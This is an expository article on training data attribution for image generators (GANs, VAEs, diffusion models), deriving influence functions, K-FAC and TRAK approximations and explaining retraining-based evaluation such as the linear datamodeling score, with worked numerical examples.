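# Influence Functions and Shapley Data Valuation for Image Generators

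## Image generators and the leave-out question

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a chosen behaviour of a trained model. Influence functions, from robust statistics, and Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are two ways to compute these scores. Researchers first used both on models that predict labels and later adapted them to image generators, where a score may apply to a single image or to everything that one artist or company supplied.

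Suppose a model generates a picture of a harbour at dusk, and an illustrator whose portfolio was in the training set asks how much that portfolio influenced the picture. Searching the portfolio for similar harbours could give the wrong answer. The illustrator's harbours may have made no difference, because the training set held thousands of others, while the illustrator's portraits may have affected the brushwork. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warned in *TRAK*, which introduced an attribution method of the same name, that visual similarity does not fully capture how one image influences a model's behaviour on another.

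Researchers therefore ask what the model would do if those images had been absent from training. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) starts with an artist who has this complaint and defines the counterfactual exactly. A training procedure $A$ turns a dataset $D$ and some randomness $\xi$ (the starting weights, the order of the data) into a model. For a set of images $B$, the counterfactual model is $A(D \setminus B;\, \xi)$, trained with the same procedure, settings and randomness on everything except $B$. One then gives the original and counterfactual models the same prompt and sampling noise and compares the two pictures.

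Leave-out retraining means training the model again without some of the data and measuring what changes. Researchers judge attribution scores against its results, but it takes a lot of computation because each set of removed examples needs its own training run. An influence function avoids retraining by using the trained model's derivatives to estimate how a measured quantity would change if some training examples had slightly less weight.

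The effect of leaving an image out of the training set depends on which other images are left out with it. If the set holds two near-identical photographs, removing either one may change almost nothing because the other remains, but removing both may change a good deal. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) distinguish the influence of a single example from that of a group, and cite work in which a group's total effect was much larger than the sum of its members' effects. Adding up the effects of individual pictures is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the effect of a whole portfolio. Shapley values address this by averaging a contributor's marginal gain over all the orders in which contributors could join.

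### How the three kinds of generator learn

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes a real or generated image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set. Training alternates between the two. It first updates the discriminator, using a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, to make its estimates more accurate. It then updates the generator, using a fresh batch of generated images, to raise the probabilities the discriminator assigns to its images.

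The generator's update uses no training images directly, which matters for attribution. A training photograph affects the generator only through the discriminator, so the generator's loss has no term for that photograph.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) proposed the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that maps an image to a distribution over short codes and a decoder that maps a code back to an image. After training, the decoder can make a new image from a code drawn from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Training adjusts both networks to raise a score, which is the quality of the decoder's reconstruction of each training image minus a penalty for codes that stray from that bell-shaped distribution. The score is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model, usually called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Every training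 image has its own term in the score, which is not true for a GAN.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) has a compact account of one training step. The procedure draws a training image $x$, a timestep $t$ and a sample of random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes image and noise in proportions that $t$ determines. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise. The diffusion loss is the average squared error of that prediction, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard:

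$$\ell(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\left\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ is its prediction, and the timestep $t$ is the noise level. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $t$ rises, so the mixture goes from nearly the clean image at low timesteps to nearly pure noise at high ones. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the image and the noise have equal weights of about 0.71. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over timesteps and noise draws, estimated in practice from a finite sample of both.

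The exact lower bound on an image's log-probability weights the timesteps unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, reducing the emphasis on low-noise timesteps, and got better images. The diffusion loss is therefore related to an image's log-probability but is not an exact bound on it.

To produce a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each timestep, often over as many as a thousand steps. The sampling seed fixes the starting noise and any later random draws.

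Two variants matter for the experiments on larger models. Latent diffusion, the design behind the open text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, adds and removes noise in the compressed space of a separately trained encoder rather than on the pixels. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learning only a correction, $W = W_0 + UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a LoRA-tuned Stable Diffusion as one of its test cases, alongside small diffusion models trained from scratch.

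Fine-tuning narrows the leave-out question to the images in the fine-tuning set. Removing one of them doesn't change the base model, which may have learned from similar images during its own training. A small effect can therefore mean that the base model had already learned what the image would add. Murata and colleagues train a separate LoRA on a frozen base model for each source of images, so discarding a LoRA gives exactly the model they would have built without that source. This works only for models built this way from the start.

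### Why generators are harder than classifiers

For a classifier, if a test photograph shows a dog, the effect of leaving out training images is the change in the loss on the correct label, "dog", after retraining without them. A generated image has no correct label, and Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, describe two resulting problems. First, it is unclear which behaviour to attribute, since some training images may account for a picture's background and others for the object in front. Second, it is unclear how to check an attribution, because there is no fixed output to compare before and after retraining.

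The natural substitute for a label is the probability of generating the picture. This probability is hard to compute for all three kinds of generator. A GAN defines it only implicitly; Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it by smoothing over a sample of generated images, and warned that the method has high variance and performs poorly in high dimensions. For a VAE, the probability is an integral over all possible codes, which has no practical exact solution. For diffusion models, it can be computed exactly only in restricted settings, and its gradient, which influence functions require, is even harder to compute.

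Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, use stand-ins for a picture's log-probability, such as the diffusion loss on the picture, its ELBO, or the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps that led to it. To test the ELBO as a stand-in, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, compared changes in it with changes in a more computationally demanding estimate of the log-probability on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two correlated strongly. The most influential groups were stable, though the ranking of less influential groups could in principle be distorted.

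A classifier has a fixed test set, but an image generator can produce unlimited pictures. Researchers running an attribution experiment must therefore choose which pictures to explain, and their results may not hold for others.

A fair comparison requires the same sampling seed, because the same model produces different pictures from different seeds, and that variation would obscure any effect of the data. Georgiev and colleagues found that two diffusion models trained on the same dataset tend to produce similar images from the same seed. Researchers can therefore fix the seed, regenerate "the same" picture after retraining, and look for differences.

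Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues cite work in which diffusion models trained on non-overlapping sets of images gave nearly identical pictures from the same seed, once the sets were large enough. With sets that large, removing influential images and retraining may hardly change the picture, even if those images were identified correctly.

### One picture or the whole model

Attribution for image generators can explain either a single generated image or a property of the whole model, such as the quality or diversity of thousands of its images. For a single image, the number whose change is being explained is called the measurement. An example is the diffusion loss on the harbour picture. For the whole model, the number is called the utility, and it scores the model trained on a given set of contributors' images. A common utility is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics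 of a large set of generated images with those of real ones.

A contributor's effect on one generated image can differ completely from their value to the model as a whole. Someone who contributes ten thousand cat photographs may add more than anyone to the model's diversity without affecting the harbour picture. A single painter of harbours may matter a great deal to that picture but leave no trace in an average over thousands. In *GUDA*, Murata and colleagues distinguish their own scores, which concern one generated sample, from Shapley-style work on diffusion models, which values contributors globally. Most influence-function studies explain a measurement, while most Shapley studies explain a utility, so we can't assume their rankings will agree.

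### Four retraining tests

The simplest test leaves out a single training image. If $m$ is the measurement and $\theta(D)$ the weights after training on $D$, the leave-one-out effect of image $z$ is

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)),$$

the definition of influence in Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. When $m$ is a loss, a negative value means that the image helped: the loss is lower with it than without it. Testing every image in this way would take one training run per image plus one for the full set, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 comes to 50,001 runs. Experiments of this kind have to settle for a few images.

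A second test is to retrain the model on random subsets, typically half of the training set at a time, and check whether the scores predict which subsets give a higher or lower measurement. The result is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* and which is now the standard metric. The same retrained models can be used to test every attribution method on every generated picture. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, trained 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of CIFAR-10, and could then use them to evaluate any set of scores.

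The third test removes the images that a method ranks highest for one picture, retrains the model, and measures how much the picture or its loss has changed. This requires many retraining runs, because each picture and each method produces its own list of images to remove. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a typical design. It removes the top 1,000 training images for a generated picture, trains from scratch, regenerates the picture from the same seed, and compares the two versions by pixel distance and by similarity under CLIP, a network that maps images with similar content to similar vectors. To reduce the number of runs, *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) pools the lists of 20 pictures, each covering 2% of the training set, so that up to 40% of the data can be removed at once. Removing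 that much data makes it harder to attribute a change in any one picture to its own list.

The last test removes all of one contributor's training images. A contributor is a person or organization whose images the method scores as one group. Murata and colleagues call this test leave-one-group-out retraining in *GUDA*. With $N$ groups it requires $N+1$ models, far fewer than testing each image separately. For large models, they retrain only from a fixed pretrained starting point, so the test covers only the fine-tuning data. Experimenters can track how either a measurement or a utility changes when they remove a contributor's images.

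### A linear datamodeling score by hand

A small example with invented numbers shows what the LDS measures. The training set has six images, A to F, and the measurement is the diffusion loss on one generated picture. An attribution method gives each image a score for how much its presence lowers that loss. In thousandths, the scores are 5 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D, 0 for E and −1 for F. The experimenter draws five subsets of three images, adds up the scores in each, and ranks the subsets from highest to lowest total. The experimenter then trains a model on each subset, which is the step that takes the most computation, and ranks the subsets again by the loss their models reach, from lowest to highest.

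| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 1 | 0.031 | 1 |
| A, D, E | 6 | 2 | 0.036 | 3 |
| B, C, F | 4 | 3 | 0.034 | 2 |
| B, D, F | 3 | 4 | 0.041 | 5 |
| D, E, F | 0 | 5 | 0.039 | 4 |

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings. With no ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a subset and $n$ is the number of subsets. The absolute differences here are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 4 and the LDS is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. An LDS of 1 would mean the two orders match perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no relation. A full evaluation repeats the calculation for many generated pictures and averages the results. Papers often report the LDS as a percentage.

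Five subsets are too few for real use, because a random ordering of five would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are needed in practice.

The LDS depends only on order, so multiplying all six scores by ten would leave it at 0.8, even though the predicted effects would then be ten times too large or too small. A rank correlation can't test how well scores predict the exact magnitude of a change, although Georgiev and colleagues describe the LDS that way. The test also removes half the data at a time, far more than one image, and assumes that effects add up.

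### Retraining noise

Training the same model twice on the same images produces two somewhat different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Diffusion training also uses random timesteps and random noise at every step. Retraining noise is the difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. These training seeds are separate from the sampling seed, which is used only when a trained model generates an image.

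Suppose an unlucky seed had given the first subset in the table a loss of 0.037 instead of 0.031. Its actual rank would drop from first to third, and the LDS would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the attribution scores stayed the same.

Even when both runs use the same training seed, leaving out one image changes the training batches, and the two runs can then diverge in ways that have little to do with what that image shows. The usual remedy is to train several models on each dataset and average the measurement. Zheng and colleagues used three seeds per subset, and Georgiev and colleagues used five.

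Averaging over $R$ seeds divides the variance of the noise by $R$, so detecting a small effect takes many seeds. Suppose that leaving out one image shifts the loss by a tenth of the typical spread between seeds. For that shift to be two standard errors from zero, one would need about 800 models trained with the image and 800 without it. Half-size subsets differ from each other by far more than one image, which is one reason the LDS is easier to measure than a leave-one-out effect.

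Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much the noise lowers the correlation in a random-subset test. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from the training seed, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. Then

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

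The formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and under a Gaussian assumption the rank correlation also shrinks towards zero. The estimate of $\lambda$ for a small classifier on CIFAR-10 was 3.43, meaning the seed contributed more than three times as much variance as the data. At that ratio, scores that predicted the expected outcomes perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. The estimates for two language models were much lower, 0.19 and 0.39, so the classifier's figure may not apply to an image generator.

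A low LDS can therefore come from poor scores or from too few seeds, and values from studies with different numbers of seeds are not strictly comparable. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, used as many seeds as their budget allowed because the LDS of several methods, including influence functions, rose with the number of seeds. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs.

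Averages can also hide an effect of the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat a trained model as one random draw from a distribution and ask how leaving out an example changes the whole distribution. In a toy regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions much more variable from run to run. A leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds would miss most of the second point's effect. Relying on one run has a plainer practical risk. *f-INE* (2025) warns that someone may delete data that seem unimportant in a single run, then find that they matter in the next.

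## Deriving influence estimates for diffusion models

Influence functions date from Hampel's work in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. They treat the removal of a training image as a gradual reduction of its weight in the training loss. The estimate comes from calculating how the trained model would shift if that weight were lowered by a tiny amount, then extrapolating the shift linearly to a weight of zero.

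### The influence formula

Training on $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ell(\theta, x_n)$. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at that minimum. To study one image $x_k$, subtract $w$ times its loss and minimise again:

$$\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, L(\theta) - w\,\ell(\theta, x_k) \,\big].$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary training. Setting $w = 1/N$ cancels the image's term, which is the same as leaving it out.

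The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $w$

$$\nabla L(\theta(w)) - w\,\nabla \ell(\theta(w), x_k) = 0.$$

Since the left side stays at zero as $w$ changes, its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero too. Differentiating and then setting $w = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} - \nabla \ell(\theta^*, x_k) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw} = H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta^*, x_k),$$

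where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. The last step turns a change in the weights into a change in the measurement $m$. By the chain rule, $m$ changes at the rate $\nabla m^\top d\theta/dw$, and leaving the image out means moving $w$ by $1/N$:

$$m(\theta(D \setminus x_k)) - m(\theta(D)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta^*, x_k).$$

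The right side is the influence score. It estimates the leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed, so when $m$ is a loss, a positive score means the image helped.

The training image's gradient is the direction the weights would move to fit that image worse. The inverse Hessian rescales this movement, making it large in directions where the training loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The measurement's gradient then converts the movement into a change in the measurement. For a group of images, the formula adds their gradients, so the group's score is the sum of its members' scores.

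### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose the training set is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on each example is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training gives the mean, $\theta^* = 4$. The Hessian is 1.

Leaving out 10 moves the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The formula estimates this change as −1.2, which is the gradient of the loss on 10, $4 - 10 = -6$, divided by $N = 5$. It underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all five numbers. Removing 10 reduces that curvature by one fifth, so the mean moves further. Dividing by the remaining curvature, $1 - \frac{1}{5}$, gives the exact change, $-1.2 / 0.8 = -1.5$.

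Now let the measurement be the loss on a query at 9. The removal raises it from $\frac{1}{2}(4-9)^2 = 12.5$ to $\frac{1}{2}(2.5-9)^2 = 21.125$, a rise of 8.625. The measurement's gradient is $4 - 9 = -5$, so the formula predicts a rise of $-5 \times -1.2 = 6.0$. Using the repaired shift of −1.5 raises the prediction to 7.5. The remaining 1.125 of the actual rise comes from the curvature of the measurement, which a straight-line estimate leaves out.

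Summing scores can also mislead. In the example, the number 4 has a score of zero because removing it alone leaves the mean at 4. Removing 4 and 10 together lowers the mean to 2, a shift of −2, but the summed scores still predict a shift of −1.2. With 50,000 images instead of five numbers, the correction is usually tiny for a single image but may not be for a large group.

### Choosing what to measure

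In a diffusion model, $\ell$ is the diffusion loss on a training image, and $m$ is one of the three proxies that Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues use for the probability of generating the picture.

The simplest quantity to measure is the diffusion loss on the generated picture. The ELBO weights the timesteps differently, so its gradient is a reweighted version of the loss gradient with the opposite sign. Both need only the finished picture.

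The probability of the sampling path needs the whole sequence of partly denoised pictures, from pure noise $x^{(T)}$ to the result $x^{(0)}$:

$$\log p_\theta(x^{(0:T)}) = \log p(x^{(T)}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x^{(t-1)} \mid x^{(t)}).$$

The starting noise does not depend on the weights. Each later term is high when the next picture in the sequence is close to the one the network predicted. This measurement covers only one sequence, and other sequences could have produced the same final picture.

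Georgiev and colleagues chose to explain individual steps of the sampling process. Pausing at step $t$ and finishing the process many times with new random draws gives a distribution of possible final images, and they measure a property of that distribution. For one generated horse, the share of final images that a classifier recognised as a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, counting down towards zero. Scores from those steps therefore concern the appearance of the horse more than, for example, the background. The same training image can have a positive score at early steps and a negative one later. Computing the gradient also takes less computation, since it passes through the network once instead of through the whole sampling process.

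All these measurements are averages that must be estimated from random draws. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues used 250 draws of timestep and noise per image on CIFAR-10. The training gradient is also averaged over random alterations of the training images, such as flips, but the measurement is not, because it concerns the picture exactly as the model generated it.

### Two Gauss–Newton approximations

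The CIFAR-10 model in that study has 38.3 million weights. Its Hessian would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries and take up nearly six petabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian might also not be invertible, or it might have negative eigenvalues, which would make the formula move the weights the wrong way in some directions.

The usual replacement is a Gauss–Newton matrix. One writes the loss on an example as $h(f(\theta))$, with a convex outer function $h$. By the chain rule its Hessian has two parts:

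$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top (\nabla^2 h)\, J \;+\; \sum_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial f_i}\,\nabla^2 f_i,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part, averaged over the training data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives the reason for preferring it: the first part never has negative eigenvalues, while the part it drops can. The approximation is exact if $f$ is linear in the weights.

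A loss can be split into $h$ and $f$ in more than one way, and Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues compare two. The first takes $f$ to be the network's noise prediction and $h$ the squared error. This gives

$$G_{\text{model}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,J^\top J\,\big], \qquad J = \nabla_\theta\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

with $x_t$ standing for the mixture of image and noise at timestep $t$. The assumption is that the network's output changes linearly with its weights near the trained model. The second split takes $f = \exp(-\ell)$ and $h = -\log$, which gives

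$$G_{\text{loss}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla \ell(\theta, x_n)\, \nabla \ell(\theta, x_n)^\top\,\big],$$

a matrix also known as the empirical Fisher. Here the exponential of the negative loss has to be linear in the weights, which is harder to justify because the squared error already curves.

In the five-number example, the two matrices differ by a factor of ten. The model's output is $\theta$ itself, which is linear in $\theta$, so the first matrix equals the true Hessian, 1. The second is the average squared gradient, $(9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36)/5 = 10$, and using it would give a predicted shift of −0.12 instead of −1.2. The ranking doesn't change here because the model has only one weight, so every score shrinks by the same factor. In a model with millions of weights, the error differs by direction and can change the ranking too.

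Computing $J$ directly is infeasible because the output for one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and each needs 38.3 million derivatives. Instead, one can sample a noise target from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, compute the gradient of the squared error against that target, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. The average of many such products approximates $G_{\text{model}}$ up to a constant factor. The empirical Fisher uses the real noise from training and averages the gradient over timesteps and noise before multiplying. This gives only one product per training image, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of images.

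### K-FAC and its eigenvalue correction

Even the Gauss–Newton matrix is too large to store, so K-FAC makes two further approximations. It first ignores interactions between layers, leaving one block per layer, and then approximates each block by the Kronecker product of two small matrices. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates these two approximations from the linearisation above.

For one layer, let $a$ be the vector of inputs and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights consists of all products of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $b$. The exact block is an average of products, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of averages:

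$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,aa^\top \otimes bb^\top\,\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[bb^\top\big] = A \otimes B.$$

Here $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of $A \otimes B$ is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$, so only the small matrices need inverting. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its exact block has about 69 billion entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 524,288. For the whole CIFAR-10 model, the K-FAC inverse took up 1.57 gigabytes.

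The replacement is accurate when the size of the inputs is unrelated to the size of the gradients, but can be inaccurate otherwise. For example, if a layer has one input $a$ and one output with gradient $b$, $a^2$ and $b^2$ might both be 1 in half the cases and both be 3 in the other half. The average of the products is then $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, but the product of the averages is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors of $A \otimes B$) and remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), this takes one extra pass over the data. In the small case above, EK-FAC recovers the 5. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues found that the correction improved attribution in every configuration they tried.

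Diffusion networks also contain convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, and attention layers, which apply the same weights to every element of a sequence. One variant of K-FAC computes the products at each position and then sums them, while the other sums over positions first. The first variant is exact for a purely linear network with squared error and gave noticeably better scores.

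### Damping

To make the inverse stable, implementations add a small damping constant $\lambda$ to the matrix's diagonal and invert $G + \lambda I$. Along a direction with curvature $s$, the formula then divides by $s + \lambda$ instead of $s$. This barely matters where the curvature is large, but it prevents enormous shifts where the curvature is close to zero. In the five-number example, damping of $\lambda = 1$ would halve the predicted shift from −1.2 to −0.6. With very heavy damping, the Hessian has almost no effect, and the score is approximately the dot product of the two gradients, scaled down.

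Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues used a default damping of $10^{-8}$ for K-FAC and found that most sufficiently small values worked. Methods based on random projections often failed when the damping was too small. Tuning the damping against a random-subset test requires retraining hundreds of models, which influence functions are meant to avoid.

### Storing the gradients

The calculation has two stages. The first computes the measurement's gradient for each generated picture, multiplies it by the inverse matrix, and stores the result. The second computes each training image's gradient and takes its inner product with every stored vector, so one pass over the training set is enough for many generated pictures.

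Each stored vector has one number per model weight, so compression helps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied EK-FAC to language models, compressed each gradient by keeping only its main components. This works poorly for diffusion models, probably because each gradient is an average over many timesteps and noise draws and can't be reduced to a few main components. Rounding every number to 8 bits left the influence ranking of the training images almost unchanged. At that precision, the vectors for 200 pictures took up 7.66 gigabytes.

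On one A100 graphics processor, building the K-FAC matrix for CIFAR-10 took 35 hours, and the pass over the training gradients took just under six. The matrix can be reused for new pictures, but the pass must be repeated unless the compressed gradients of all 50,000 training images are stored, which would take about 1.9 terabytes.

### TRAK and random projection

TRAK reduces the dimension of the gradients before inverting any matrix. Park and colleagues derive it first for classifiers. They replace the network's output $f$ with its linear approximation at the trained weights, so the network behaves like a regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla f$. They then use a random matrix $P$, with far fewer columns than there are weights, to project each gradient to a short vector $\phi = P^\top \nabla f$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with enough columns, this projection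 changes the inner products between gradients only slightly.

The third step applies a known leave-one-out approximation for regression. With the short vectors of all training examples stacked as the rows of $\Phi$, the score of example $i$ for a query $z$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\, r_i .$$

The residual $r_i$ is large when the model fits example $i$ badly. For a classifier, it is one minus the probability of the correct label. The same formula applies to the five numbers, without any projection. Every $\phi$ is 1, $\Phi^\top \Phi$ is 5, and the residual of 10 is $10 - 4 = 6$, so including 10 raises the mean by an estimated $6/5 = 1.2$. The full regression formula also divides by $1 - \phi_i^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$, which here is $1 - \frac{1}{5}$, the same correction as before. Park and colleagues omitted this denominator because it had little effect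 in their experiments.

The complete method averages over several models trained on random subsets, then sets small scores to zero and moves the others towards it. Versions for diffusion models usually use a single trained model. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) writes that version with damping, and for one training image it comes to

$$\tau_i = \phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1} \gamma,$$

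where $\phi_i$ is now the projected gradient of the diffusion loss on image $i$ and $\gamma$ is the projected gradient of the measurement. The residual has gone because the output being linearised is now the loss itself.

This substitution also changes the Hessian approximation. For a classifier, $\Phi$ holds gradients of the model's output, and Park and colleagues note that their score matches an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix. With gradients of the loss, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ becomes a projected empirical Fisher, which requires a stricter assumption. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues projected the gradients to 32,768 dimensions for a subset of 5,000 CIFAR-10 cars and horses. With only 5,000 gradient vectors, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has rank at most 5,000, so it can't be inverted without damping.

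*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traced the error from each step of TRAK. The regression formula added little error. The linearisation and the projection could each add a lot, especially when the projected vectors were much shorter than the list of weights. TRAK therefore didn't preserve the exact ranking of training examples, but it still separated strong influences from weak ones. The main theorems cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes the diffusion models here. No one has established how fast the projection's size should increase as the network grows.

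### Earlier methods as choices within one framework

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues show that earlier attribution methods for diffusion models all follow the influence formula but put different quantities into it. D-TRAK, by Zheng and colleagues, replaces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$ with the squared size of the prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, as if the correct noise were always zero. DataInf, by Kwon and colleagues, uses the empirical Fisher, but inverts a simple matrix for each example and averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. Kwon and colleagues had avoided K-FAC because they believed it depended too much on a network's architecture.

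| Method | Measurement | Matrix in place of the Hessian | Way of reducing the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC influence | Loss, ELBO or sampling path | Gauss–Newton matrix of the network's output | K-FAC with eigenvalue correction |
| TRAK for diffusion models | Diffusion loss | Empirical Fisher | Random projection |
| Georgiev and colleagues' version | Likelihood at one sampling step | Empirical Fisher | Random projection |
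| D-TRAK | Squared size of the predicted noise | Empirical Fisher of that substitute | Random projection |
| DataInf | Diffusion loss | Empirical Fisher | Swapping the average and the inverse |

Unlike the other methods, D-TRAK replaces the loss that the model minimised with a different function, so the derivation doesn't justify it. Zheng and colleagues chose the substitute because it performed better in tests. The framework explains part of its effect. Swapping the target would leave $G_{\text{model}}$ unchanged, because the true noise does not appear in that matrix. With the empirical Fisher, the swap changes the matrix as well as the gradients. Why this helps remains unclear. K-FAC influence with the ordinary loss later did better than D-TRAK on random-subset tests.

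### When the conditions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, that training reached it, and that leaving out the data changes the model only slightly. Diffusion models violate the first assumption, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. They often violate the second, because training stops after a fixed number of steps. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues trained for longer than Zheng and colleagues, because the loss at some timesteps was still falling under the shorter schedule. The third assumption fails when a test removes half the dataset.

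Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes a shift from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the weights near their trained values.
- A model that had not converged would have kept changing even with all its data.
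- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- The calculation with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

The third part shows up in the five-number example if training stops early, at 3.5. Retraining to the end without the 10 gives 2.5, a shift of −1.0, which combines −1.5 from the removal with +0.5 from the extra training. The influence formula estimates −1.3, which is closer to the effect of the removal than to the measured shift.

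Only the last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense, Bae and colleagues argue. The first three mean that the formula answers a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained weights $\theta_s$, converged or not, and solves

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; w\,\ell(\theta, x_k) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2 .$$

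The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error, $D_n$ is the squared distance between the new and old predictions. The second term raises the loss on $x_k$, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values. For a diffusion model, this means adjusting a trained network to denoise one image worse while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

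To find out what the formula measures, Bae and colleagues trained several classifiers on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits and removed 20 random examples from each classifier's training set, one at a time. They compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under three procedures.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with further training from the trained weights | Correlation with the PBRF |
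|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relation, and most of the correlations with retraining fall in that range. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be due to chance, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52. The study's closest model to an image generator was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs digits. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap in the autoencoder too. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the error from the linear approximation.

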